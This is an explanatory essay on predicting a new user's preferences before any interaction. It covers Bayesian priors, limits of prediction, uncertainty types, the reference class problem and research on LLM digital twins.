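# Predicting a new user's preferences before any interaction, and whether perfect prediction is possible

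## What it means to predict a new user's preferences

Predicting a new user's preferences means estimating what someone wants before the predictor has any of that person's choices, ratings or messages to learn from. Shop assistants do this whenever a stranger walks in, as do AI assistants and recommender systems, which are programs that suggest films or products. Engineers who work on the problem mostly want to improve the guess, while philosophers have been more interested in whether anyone with enough knowledge could predict a person without error.

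Suppose two people ask an AI assistant the same question about the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants a clinically precise answer, with the anatomy spelled out and the evidence behind each treatment. The other is a patient with no medical background who wants to know in plain language what to do. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. They point out that the best answer for one user hinders the other, and that neither will volunteer which kind they want.

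The assistant has received identical words from both users. If it knows nothing else about them, any rule it follows must give both the same answer, or the same odds of each answer if the rule involves chance. An answer written for one will serve the other badly, and a compromise, half anatomy and half plain advice, may suit neither. Background information could distinguish them. This is whatever the predictor knows about a person before first contact, such as age, place, occupation or the task at hand. Occupation would help a great deal here, though presumably some physical therapists with a sore back would also prefer the plain version.

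### Preference, choice, enjoyment and considered judgement

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation. Because the evaluation is subjective, the therapist can prefer the technical answer whether or not it is better in any impersonal sense. She may also think both answers are poor, since a preference only compares them.

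Everyday English uses "preference" more loosely. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four meanings. When he says that his dog prefers ground beef to dry food, he means that the dog enjoys it more. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it superior, whether or not she enjoys it more. A waiter who asks which dish Jill prefers only wants to know which she will choose. "Racial preferences" in hiring mean favouring some applicants, without implying that anyone likes them better. Favouring has little to do with predicting what a person wants, but the other three senses matter because a predictor can be right about one and wrong about the others.

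Suppose Anna is about to watch one of four films. If asked to rank them, she would put the thriller first, and that is her preference. The comedy fills most of the screen, and she plays it without looking further, so that is her choice. She would enjoy the musical most, although she expects to hate it. If she thought it over calmly with all the relevant facts, she would put the documentary first, and that is her considered judgement. A predictor could name any of the four films and be right about her preference, her choice, her enjoyment or her considered judgement, depending on the film.

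Anna is invented, but researchers have studied each of these gaps. The gap between preference and choice is the most disputed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest called Erna can take an apple or nothing. She politely takes nothing because the apple is the last piece of fruit in the basket. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. An observer who saw only her refusal might conclude that she doesn't like apples.

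Hausman thinks economists should use "preferences" to mean total comparative evaluations, rankings that take in every consideration the person judges relevant, which can include good manners. On that reading, Erna prefers leaving the last apple to taking it, and the observer went wrong by describing the option as "an apple". This seems right, but it closes the gap between preference and choice only for people who choose with care. Hausman himself says that total rankings determine choices "unless there is a blunder in execution", and Anna's comedy was a blunder. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, which would remove the gap, but economists have largely not followed him. One difficulty is that people seem to have preferences where they have no choice, such as which prize they would like to win in a lottery.

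Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. Their opening example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters and keeps getting shocked. A predictor who studied only his choices could forecast them well but would learn nothing about the shocks.

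People with ordinary memories show a milder version of this. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment on 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer for half of them. The added minute was mildly uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came just before it. The patients who had the extra minute experienced more total discomfort but afterwards rated the whole procedure as less bad. In related experiments, people generally chose to repeat the episode they remembered most favourably. So predicting which of two options a person will pick may require a different answer from predicting which will hurt them least.

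Considered judgement also differs from choice in more familiar ways. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, a four-month field study of online DVD rentals, found that the same customers kept "should" films, such as documentaries, significantly longer than "want" films, such as action films. This suggests that documentaries appealed to customers more when they ordered them than when they were choosing what to watch that evening. However, holding times are only indirect evidence, and we cannot tell from them which of these two rankings a customer would endorse on reflection.

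Online platforms try to find out what users want by watching what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want. In the model, a user can spend long sessions on a platform and get very little out of them, and a platform can keep raising engagement until its users abruptly quit. The model doesn't establish how often this happens, but it does show that predicting clicks and predicting preferences are separate tasks, and that success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

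A predictor might aim for considered judgement, which seems the most respectable of the four targets but is also the hardest to check. Philosophers usually define it as the ranking a person would have after thorough deliberation with full information and no errors of reasoning, and hardly anyone is ever in that position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to work out such a ranking from a person's actual preferences and circumstances.

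### Belief before the first choice

A predictor needs numbers to reason precisely about preferences. Utilities are numbers assigned to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. If Anna prefers the thriller to the comedy, their utilities could be 2 and 1, or 100 and 3, because only the order matters. Such numbers exist only if the person's ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles. They don't measure pleasure, although "utility" once meant that.

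In programs that learn preferences, the size of the difference between two options' utilities usually matters, as well as which is higher. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a standard model in which an option's utility is a weighted sum of its attributes plus a random error. For a traveller choosing between a train and a car, the attributes might be minutes and francs, and the weights record how much each minute and each franc counts against a trip. The traveller's preferences are then the list of weights. The greater an option's lead in utility, the more likely the traveller is to choose it, and the error term accounts for the times they choose the other one.

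The predictor cannot see the weights. What it can have is a probability distribution over them. A prior is the distribution the predictor holds before observing anything the person does, and a posterior is the prior after the predictor has updated it on the person's answers or choices. Bayes' rule is the recipe for the update. Write *h* for a hypothesis about what the person prefers and *D* for the data, the choices observed so far:

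$$p(h \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid h)\, p(h)}{p(D)}$$

The probability of the hypothesis given the observed choices is its prior probability, multiplied by the probability of those choices if the hypothesis were true, and divided by their overall probability.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten people who ask an assistant about back pain want a technical answer and the rest want a plain one. The assistant shows a new user the opening lines of both, and the user picks the technical version. People who want the technical answer pick it 90% of the time, and people who want the plain one pick it 20% of the time, out of curiosity or carelessness. The probability that this user wants the technical answer is then 0.1 × 0.9 divided by (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2), or one third. The choice has more than tripled the probability, but the user is still more likely to want the plain answer.

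A cold start is the stage before any of this, when the predictor has observed no choice by this user at all. The set of data is empty, an empty set is equally probable under every hypothesis, and so Bayes' rule changes nothing:

$$p(h \mid D = \varnothing) = p(h)$$

Arcanjo and colleagues define the cold start as the point at which the belief about the user is exactly the prior, so any merit in the first guess comes from the prior. The assistant in the example would give everyone the plain answer and disappoint one person in ten.

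The predictor can still use what is known about a new user. Its prior can vary with background information, so a physical therapist might start at 80% for the technical answer and a retired bus driver at 3%. At the other extreme, an uninformed prior in the travel model centres every weight on zero, so it does not even predict that people dislike long journeys.

The name "cold start" comes from research on recommender systems, where it has covered two different problems. Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002), in *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, used it for new items. A system that recommends films using only other people's ratings has no basis for recommending a film that nobody has rated. In a footnote, they credit a 1997 paper by H. Guo with an earlier use of the term, for a seller that knows almost nothing about its customers' preferences. They regard new items and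 new users as symmetrical problems, provided the system has some facts about the user, such as age and occupation, just as it has facts about a new film, such as its cast.

For Bose and colleagues, someone who has used an assistant for months can also be a new user when the task changes. A person may like rigorous derivations in mathematics but intuitive explanations in biology, in which case a long record of their preferences in mathematics doesn't help much in predicting their preferences in biology.

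### What perfect prediction would require

Perfect prediction means forecasting every preference of a given person, getting each forecast right, and having grounds that justify certainty. A predictor can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others.

A forecast is correct if it agrees with the person's ranking. Anna's evening illustrates why matching the next click is not enough.

Completeness means that the forecast covers all the options, and the number of possible rankings grows very quickly as options are added. Five options make 10 pairs and, leaving out ties, 120 possible rankings. Ten options make 45 pairs and 3,628,800 rankings. An old friend who knows for certain that Anna would take any film over the musical has predicted part of her ranking perfectly but may have no idea about the rest.

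Anna may have no idea either. People often manage without a full ranking: someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four. Sometimes reflection would fill the gap, and sometimes it might not, as when a person cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids of Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The correct forecast there would be that the person has no ranking to report. (Preferences may also change from one week to the next, which is a separate difficulty.)

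Justified certainty is the demand that people most easily overlook, since a forecast can be entirely correct without it. Suppose everyone alive, roughly eight billion people, has a strict ranking of the same ten options, and someone guesses each person's ranking at random. About 2,200 of the guesses will be right from top to bottom. Each of these is a correct forecast that is complete over the ten options, but the guesser had no grounds for any of them and could not tell which ones were right.

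Certainty without grounds is just as easy to reach. If the assistant starts with probability 1 that every user wants the plain answer, the rival hypothesis starts at zero and stays there, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The therapist could pick the technical version every time without changing the assistant's belief. To be justifiably certain, the assistant would need evidence that no rival hypothesis could have produced. In the worked example, this means that people who want the plain answer would never pick the technical one. Changing the 20% to zero raises the posterior from one third to 1. The assistant would also need good grounds for that zero, which are hard to find because real people get curious and click on the wrong thing.

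A predictor can fall well short of this and still be very good. If it gives the plain answer a probability of 90%, and nine in ten users do prefer that answer, the probability is accurate for the users as a group, though each user's preference remains uncertain.

How accurately a system can predict a new user's preferences today is a separate question from how accurately any system ever could. Suppose the best available system picks the preferred answer for 70% of new users. We can't tell from that figure whether better data would eliminate the errors for the other 30% or whether some would remain no matter what data anyone collected. Similarly, even if perfect prediction were proven impossible, guesses could still be right 99% of the time.

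## Telling a principled limit from a practical one

A practical limit on prediction is one that more data, better measurement or more computation would remove. A principled limit would remain regardless of the predictor's data, measurements or computation.

People who call an outcome "unpredictable" often blur this difference, because they rarely say what information the predictor had. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, describe an American teenager they call Charles. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict the grades of children like him at age 15 from 12,942 survey items collected between birth and age nine. On a scale from 1 to 4, the most accurate algorithm predicted an average of 3.15 for Charles, but he reported 1.75. Interviews with his family turned up a likely reason. Charles attended an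 online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room, where his parents could see him, to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to this, and his grades recovered.

The researchers could not have predicted Charles's grades from what they knew about him at age nine, but anyone who had looked into the basement would not have been surprised by them. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that every claim of unpredictability depends on a set of information, and that researchers should say which set they mean. Calude and Longo (2015), in *Classical, quantum and biological randomness as relative unpredictability*, argue something similar about randomness, which they treat as unpredictability relative to a particular theory and way of measuring.

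We can sometimes prove with simple arithmetic that something is unpredictable from a particular body of information. The claim that it is unpredictable from any information is much stronger, and failed attempts at prediction don't establish it, because the people who made them may have missed useful information. If someone builds a better predictor, that shows the old limit was practical. Yan and Rahal conclude that we cannot know how close today's forecasts are to the highest accuracy possible. That seems right if we have only the forecasts' track record to go on, but another kind of argument, such as one from logic, might still establish a limit on accuracy.

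### How much a forecast can explain

Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone in a population rates the same film on a twenty-point scale, and that the ratings have a variance of 9. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a typical rating lies about 3 points from the average. Write *Y* for a person's rating and *X* for whatever the predictor knows about that person. The law of total variance splits the variance into two parts:

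$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

People with the same *X* form a group that the predictor can't tell apart. Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) is the variance of the group averages, and E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] is the average variance within the groups. A rule that uses only *X* must give everyone in a group the same forecast. The group's average is the forecast with the smallest expected squared error, and the error that remains is the average variance within the groups. Lundberg and colleagues call this irreducible error, meaning that no learning method can reduce it as long as the features and the outcome stay the same.

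Suppose background information accounts for 2 of the 9 units of variance, and stable differences between people with the same background account for another 5. The remaining 2 come from fluctuation within each person. The same viewer might give the film 14 on Friday and 12 on Sunday. The best forecast before contact explains 2/9 of the variance, or 22%. A forecast based on complete knowledge of each person's stable taste would explain 7/9, or 78%.

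| What the predictor knows | Variance explained | Share | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual | 0 | 0% | 3.0 |
| Background information | 2 | 22% | 2.6 |
| Stable taste in full | 7 | 78% | 1.4 |
| Stable taste and the sources of every fluctuation | 9 | 100% | 0 |

Explaining 22% of the variance sounds respectable, but it cuts the typical error only from 3 points to about 2.6.

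The 5 units of stable difference are a practical limit, because someone could find out what this viewer generally likes. The 2 units of fluctuation are harder to classify. If tiredness caused half of them, a predictor given both the viewer's stable taste and current tiredness would explain 8/9 of the variance, or 89%. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the other unit has causes that someone could measure.

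The ceiling also depends on what the predictor forecasts. If the target is a viewer's average liking for the film over many evenings, the fluctuation averages out and the total variance is 7. Background information then explains 2/7 of it, or 29%, and complete knowledge of stable taste explains all of it.

A yes/no preference has a ceiling too. Suppose 70% of a group prefer tea to coffee and the rest prefer coffee. A rule that uses only group membership can do no more than guess "tea" with some fixed probability *q* for each member. Its chance of being right is

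$$0.7q + 0.3(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which is highest when *q* is 1. No such rule can therefore expect to be right more than 70% of the time, although a lucky streak might beat that for a while. Guessing tea for 70% of the members, to match the group's proportions, brings the expected accuracy down to 58%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call the rule that makes the best guess for each possible set of known facts the pointwise Bayes predictor. It can be wrong often, and its errors are the ones that those facts leave unavoidable.

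More information doesn't always make the best guess more accurate. Suppose a predictor learns which half of a group each member belongs to, and that 90% of one half and 50% of the other prefer tea. The best rule is still to guess tea for everyone, which is right 70% of the time, because no other guess does better for the evenly divided half. Yet the new information explains 19% of the variance in members' preferences. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong. Knowing about the two halves doesn't help a waiter who must pour for every guest without asking. A waiter who has time to ask half of the guests can ask the evenly divided ones and serve 95% of the room correctly, compared with 85% if he chooses whom to ask at random.

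### Why the boundary moves

Machine learning researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be removed with data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and can't. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Someone about to flip a coin doesn't know whether it will land heads or tails, and someone who speaks no Swahili may not know whether "kichwa" means head or tail. Both might put the odds at fifty-fifty, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

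Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what the predictor can observe, so aleatoric uncertainty is not necessarily a principled limit. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the observed features, and everything else as epistemic. By that definition, a predictor with only background information faces 7 units of aleatoric uncertainty in the film example, and 5 of them come from people's stable tastes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a geometric example in which two classes overlap when plotted on a single feature, so no rule can separate them. Adding a second feature separates them completely, although the outcomes themselves are no less random than before. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute and that each can turn into the other when the setting changes.

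Collecting more data can mean observing more people or learning more about each person. *JUCAL* (2026) associates more people with lower epistemic uncertainty and more features per person with lower aleatoric uncertainty on average, but an added feature can raise aleatoric uncertainty in a particular case. In the paper's example, a property listing looks almost certain not to sell, but adding the information that it is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the probability of a sale closer to one half. Similarly, a new user's age might make it seem almost certain that she would hate opera, and adding the information that she is training as a singer would make this less certain.

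A learner can also create a limit by throwing information away. Companies that train language models on human preferences collect many annotators' judgements of which answer is better. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for influences on those judgements that the learner doesn't see, including disagreement between annotators and lapses in their reasoning. Its method represents the resulting spread of opinion. However, *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that such methods average over the hidden context separately for each judgement, so they can't use the fact that the same annotator made many of them. In the film example, a learner like this would treat all 7 units as noise, including the 5 that come from stable taste.

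Even unlimited data may not help if it is the wrong kind. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, with a construction that fits the earlier case of a user whose taste in explanations differs between mathematics and biology. Suppose the user is equally likely to want rigorous or intuitive explanations in biology, and their choices in mathematics are unrelated to that preference. A predictor that sees only the mathematics choices will be right about biology 50% of the time, however many it sees. If choices in biology match preferences exactly, a single one reveals the preference. The uncertainty is epistemic in the sense that anyone who knew the user's preference would have none, but more mathematics choices never reduce it.

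Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data are collected. A small share of relevant data still helps, but slowly. If one choice in a thousand concerns biology, the predictor needs roughly a thousand times as many observations as it would if every choice did.

A predictor's confidence is a poor guide to which kind of limit it has reached. Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several copies of a model and measuring how much their predictions differ. Young proves that some forms of training make the copies' predictions identical without reducing the uncertainty. In the biology case, every copy could predict 50%, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that nothing was left to learn. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that researchers have used "aleatoric" for several quantities, including the randomness in the data and the uncertainty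 a model would have left after endless training. These two can differ because the model may fit the world badly.

### The reference class problem

The tea example assumed that the predictor knew which group to use. Suppose a new user is a 62-year-old nurse in a town where 70% of residents prefer tea. Among the town's over-sixties the figure is 85%, and among its nurses it is 40%. She belongs to all three groups, and each implies a different probability that she prefers tea. Hans Reichenbach described this in 1949 as the problem of the reference class. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reports that critics raised the problem as early as 1866 and shows that it affects medicine. Valid methods that use different risk factors can give the same patient very different risk estimates.

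Narrowing the group, for example to the town's nurses over sixty, makes its members more like the user but leaves fewer of them to learn from. If the predictor knows the preferences of only twelve such nurses, and seven of them prefer tea, its estimate is 58% with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 85%. A survey of 10,000 residents would estimate the town's 70% to within about one percentage point, but it would describe people who have less in common with her. Thirty-three yes/no facts can define more possible groups than there are people alive. The narrowest group contains only the user, and at the cold start the predictor has observed none of her choices.

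Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem extends well beyond theories that equate probability with frequency. He separates the metaphysical question of what makes one probability the true one for an individual from the epistemological question of which group someone should rely on. He thinks the metaphysical question disappears if we treat every probability as conditional. The nurse then has one probability of preferring tea given her town and another given her occupation, and these do not conflict. The epistemological question remains, because the café still has to decide what to serve her. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that there is no real problem, because people construct probabilities when they build models.

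Hájek's position seems more useful here. If the nurse has a settled preference for coffee, the 30% describes what the predictor knows, not her preference. Some choices of group may still be better than others.

Data can narrow disagreement between models. Suppose one model gives a thousand people an 80% chance of preferring tea, while another gives the same people 40%. Anyone who checks what a sample of them prefer will find that at least one model is badly off for that group, and can correct it. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) shows that this process, given modest amounts of data, keeps two good-faith modellers from disagreeing widely about large numbers of people. It does not produce a correct probability for any one of them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly concludes that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but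 cannot solve it for one individual. That may be good enough for a company with a million new users, though its prediction for any one of them could still be wrong.

### No interaction and no information

A predictor that has never interacted with someone can still have evidence of what that person wants, so the lack of interaction does not by itself rule out perfect prediction. The researchers who tried to forecast Charles's grades worked from survey files containing thousands of facts about each child, which other people had collected from parents, teachers and the children themselves. A user's sister could likewise tell a shop assistant a great deal before the user walked in. In the film example, anything she told the predictor about the user's taste would let it explain part of the 5 units of stable difference before contact.

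The forecasts were poor despite all that information. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction, the best entry for school grades scored 0.19. We can't tell from this score how much of the failure was unavoidable given the 12,942 items. Learning what the items jointly imply is hard with data on few children, and the researchers had grades for only 2,121. Even if every item had been a yes/no question, there would have been more possible combinations of answers than atoms in the universe. Lundberg and colleagues therefore separate irreducible error from learning error, which arises when the predictor's estimate for a group differs from the group's true average. Data on more children would reduce the learning error. Asking more questions would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error by a larger amount, making the forecasts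 worse overall.

Interaction does not always yield information. The predictor learned nothing about biology from the choices in mathematics, and it would also learn nothing from someone who clicks at random.

An argument against perfect prediction before contact needs the further premise that some relevant information becomes available only through contact. That may well be true of some preferences. If a person works out what they want only when somebody asks, no earlier record can contain the answer. But this is a claim about how people form preferences, and it does not follow from the absence of interaction alone.

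### The argument from induction

A much older argument aims to show that no forecast of this kind is ever certain. It descends from David Hume's discussion of reasoning from past to future, and applied to preferences it runs as follows:

1. A forecast of a preference that the predictor has not observed goes beyond the predictor's evidence.
2. However much evidence the predictor has, all of it could be true and the forecast still false.
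3. Justified certainty requires evidence that excludes this possibility.
4. Therefore no such forecast is justifiably certain.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman apply the same reasoning to machine learning, where a model that generalises from examples is never provably correct. Premise 3 is probably the weakest step. Most people would say they are certain the sun will rise tomorrow, without meaning that the alternative is logically impossible. If "certain" has its everyday meaning, the conclusion doesn't follow.

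A predictor can sometimes deduce a preference, but the certainty of the deduction comes from its assumptions. Suppose it assumes that everyone has one ideal amount of sugar in their tea and likes the drink less the further it gets from that amount. If a user prefers one spoonful to two, the predictor can deduce that the same user prefers two to three. The assumption is false for someone who likes tea either unsweetened or very sweet, so the deduction could be wrong for that person. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same effect in a classification problem. If the learner assumes that the boundary around a class is an upright rectangle, it can classify some new cases with certainty, but it can no longer be certain about those cases once it also allows tilted rectangles.

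The argument applies as much to whether the sun will rise tomorrow or the next loaf of bread will be nourishing as it does to preferences. It also applies to familiar users as much as new ones, since a predictor that has observed a million of someone's choices still can't be certain of the next one. The argument removes only the grounds for certainty, so every forecast could still be correct. Defining perfect prediction to include strict certainty therefore rules it out immediately, but also rules out perfect prediction of nearly everything else.

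Preferences may still be harder to predict than sunrises. A long run of tosses is a good guide to a coin's bias, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, unless someone might swap the coin. People change their minds, which is like swapping the coin, and how often they do so has to be measured.

### From missing data to logic

The easiest limits to remove are gaps in the data. The survey behind the grade forecasts did not measure the social network of a girl whom Lundberg and colleagues call Lola. An elderly neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents' address let her enrol in a better school. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.04, but hers was 3.75. Another child, Hennessey, was asked how close she was to her mother. She chose "not very close", the most distant of the four answers, but it was too mild for a home where the two physically fought. A better questionnaire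 might have helped in both cases.

Limits of cost and computation are harder to remove. Following families for years is expensive, so surveys that do it rarely include more than a few thousand. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 items to 1,000 and let them interact only in pairs, a model would still have 500,500 weights to estimate. Privacy is another limit, since people may not want to share the records that would improve a forecast. These limits are practical by definition, but people may never overcome them.

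The information available to a predictor before contact depends on when the prediction is due. Researchers predicted the grades of a girl called Bella, but her father died after they had collected the last of the data they used, so no extra question at age nine could have recorded his death. Yan and Rahal observe that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now. A new user may want soup this evening because of a cold caught this afternoon. Waiting would remove this limit, but the prediction is due before then. Whether a predictor with enough knowledge could have foreseen the cold depends on whether earlier facts determine later ones.

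A logical limit would apply even to a predictor with every fact and unlimited computing power. The example usually proposed is a person who hears the prediction and then does something else.

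## How well people are predicted from background information

Today's predictors are far from perfect, so it matters less for them whether people could defy a prediction after hearing it. Most of the recent evidence about individuals comes from research on digital twins. A digital twin is a language model given one person's data, such as survey answers or an interview transcript, and told to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers then compare its answers with the person's own.

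These twins usually have far more information about a person than a shop assistant or an AI assistant has about a new user. Many had the person's answers to 500 questions. Researchers often also test a version that has only demographic facts, such as age, education and political party, which is closer to an ordinary cold start.

### How well people agree with themselves

If a woman says in February that she would buy a blender for $30, and in March that she wouldn't, a forecast of "yes" is right the first time and wrong the second. It is hard to fault the forecaster for the miss, since her own answer changed. Researchers therefore compare forecasts with retest consistency, which is how closely people's answers match the ones they give later to the same questions.

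Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that several later studies rely on. 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three sessions in early 2025. The questions covered their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic choices, and whether they would buy each of 40 products at a randomly chosen price. In a fourth session, they answered 88 of the questions again. The two sets of answers agreed at 0.817, where 1 means every answer was identical.

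Predictions can be more accurate than a person's retest consistency. Suppose a man wants tea on 80% of mornings and coffee on the others, in no pattern. His answers on two mornings will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a forecaster who always says "tea" will be right 80% of the time. The forecaster does better because a single answer is a noisy record of the man's taste, while the forecaster has in effect averaged over many mornings. In the film example, one earlier rating would explain about 60% of the variance in a later one, while full knowledge of the viewer's stable taste would explain 78%.

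People also change their minds for reasons that a forecaster might know about. Someone who lost their job between two surveys may well give different answers about unemployment benefits. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) treats human retest figures as a lower bound on how reliable people's answers are, because the figures include real changes of opinion. But memory could inflate the figures, since a person who remembers their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent. Retest consistency is therefore a rough benchmark, and a good enough predictor could beat it.

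### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, tested digital twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants on new questions. The team, based mainly at Columbia Business School, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and had it take part in 19 studies as that person. They preregistered their plans for the studies. The 164 outcomes included whether people would share a news article, apply for a job or pay higher taxes for better healthcare. Some of the studies were new, so the model could not have learned their results in training.

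For each outcome, they measured accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{twin's answer} - \text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

On a seven-point scale, a twin that is one point off scores 5/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Answers picked at random scored 0.629, so that is a better baseline than zero. People's own retest score was 0.817, but it came from repeated questions in the original dataset, not from the 19 new studies. If the three scores are comparable, the twins covered a little over 60% of the distance from random answers to people's agreement with themselves.

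Digital twins given only 14 demographic facts about each person predicted that person's later answers almost as accurately as twins given hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and spending. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). The study later appeared in *Science Advances*, and a Scimex press release, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people they're based on*, describes the twins as only slightly more accurate than a generic persona.

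Peng and colleagues also measured, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.197, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins reflected some of the differences between individuals. The full record did help on this measure, as twins with all 500 answers had higher correlations than twins with demographics alone.

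The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were better at telling people apart on social questions than on political ones or questions with a socially desirable answer. They were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Some of their errors were consistent, with answers that showed more trust in others and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than those of the people they imitated.

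### Accurate forecasts that don't tell people apart

An accuracy of 75% and a correlation of 0.2 are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose four people rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they are to share an article, and two forecasters try to predict their ratings.

| | Actual answer | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Cleo | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | 8 |
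| Eva | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| **Accuracy** | | 95% | 70% |
| **Correlation** | | 0 | 1 |

Forecaster A knows what people typically say but nothing about these four, and so predicts the same score for each of them. A correlation with a constant is undefined, but Peng and colleagues count it as zero. Forecaster B ranks the four correctly by how keen they are but predicts three points too high for everyone.

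One outcome in the mega-study, a measure of how little control people felt they had, shows almost the same pattern. Giving the twins the full record instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. People's answers were probably similar enough that a typical answer was nearly right for most of them.

Forecaster B's mistake is much easier to fix. Asking a few people for their real answers would reveal the three-point gap, which could then be subtracted, but subtracting the same number from all of Forecaster A's predictions would not show that Eva is keener than Ben. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make this point about using twins in research in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500 and found that twins could reproduce the average effects but gave little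 information about which people differed from the average.

The right measure depends on what the predictor is for. If the goal is to avoid being badly wrong, Forecaster A's method can work well when most users want roughly the same thing. In the back-pain example, an assistant using it would give everyone the plain answer. To identify the one user in ten who wants the anatomy, the assistant needs information that correlates with how users' preferences differ.

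### Why the earlier results looked better

The first large studies of digital twins were much more encouraging. In 2024, a team led by Joon Sung Park at Stanford built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the figure for twins built from demographics was about 70%. Toubia and colleagues then reported that twins in the Twin-2K-500 dataset were 72% accurate, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they retook the questions themselves.

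These percentages of retest are easy to misread, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual can also score highly. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reconstructed the Twin-2K-500 evaluation and added a forecaster that predicted each answer to be the average of other people's answers to that question. It scored 92.6% of retest, while the twins scored 89.0%. The average also beat the twins in the paper's three other datasets, by 1.1 to 1.9 points on scales from 0 to 100.

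Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) have since rewritten their paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which now includes a baseline of this kind and simulations that use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. People gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Choosing the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time, or 75% of that rate. Simulations given only demographic information were right 60.4% of the time, so knowing a person's age, race and politics added about one percentage point.

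The results also depend on how the correlation is calculated. Peng and colleagues point out that the Park team's original study calculated correlations across questions for each person, whereas the mega-study calculated them across people for each question. A twin can score well on the first kind just by reflecting that most people agree more with some statements than with others. The earlier studies also mostly used established surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language model's training data.

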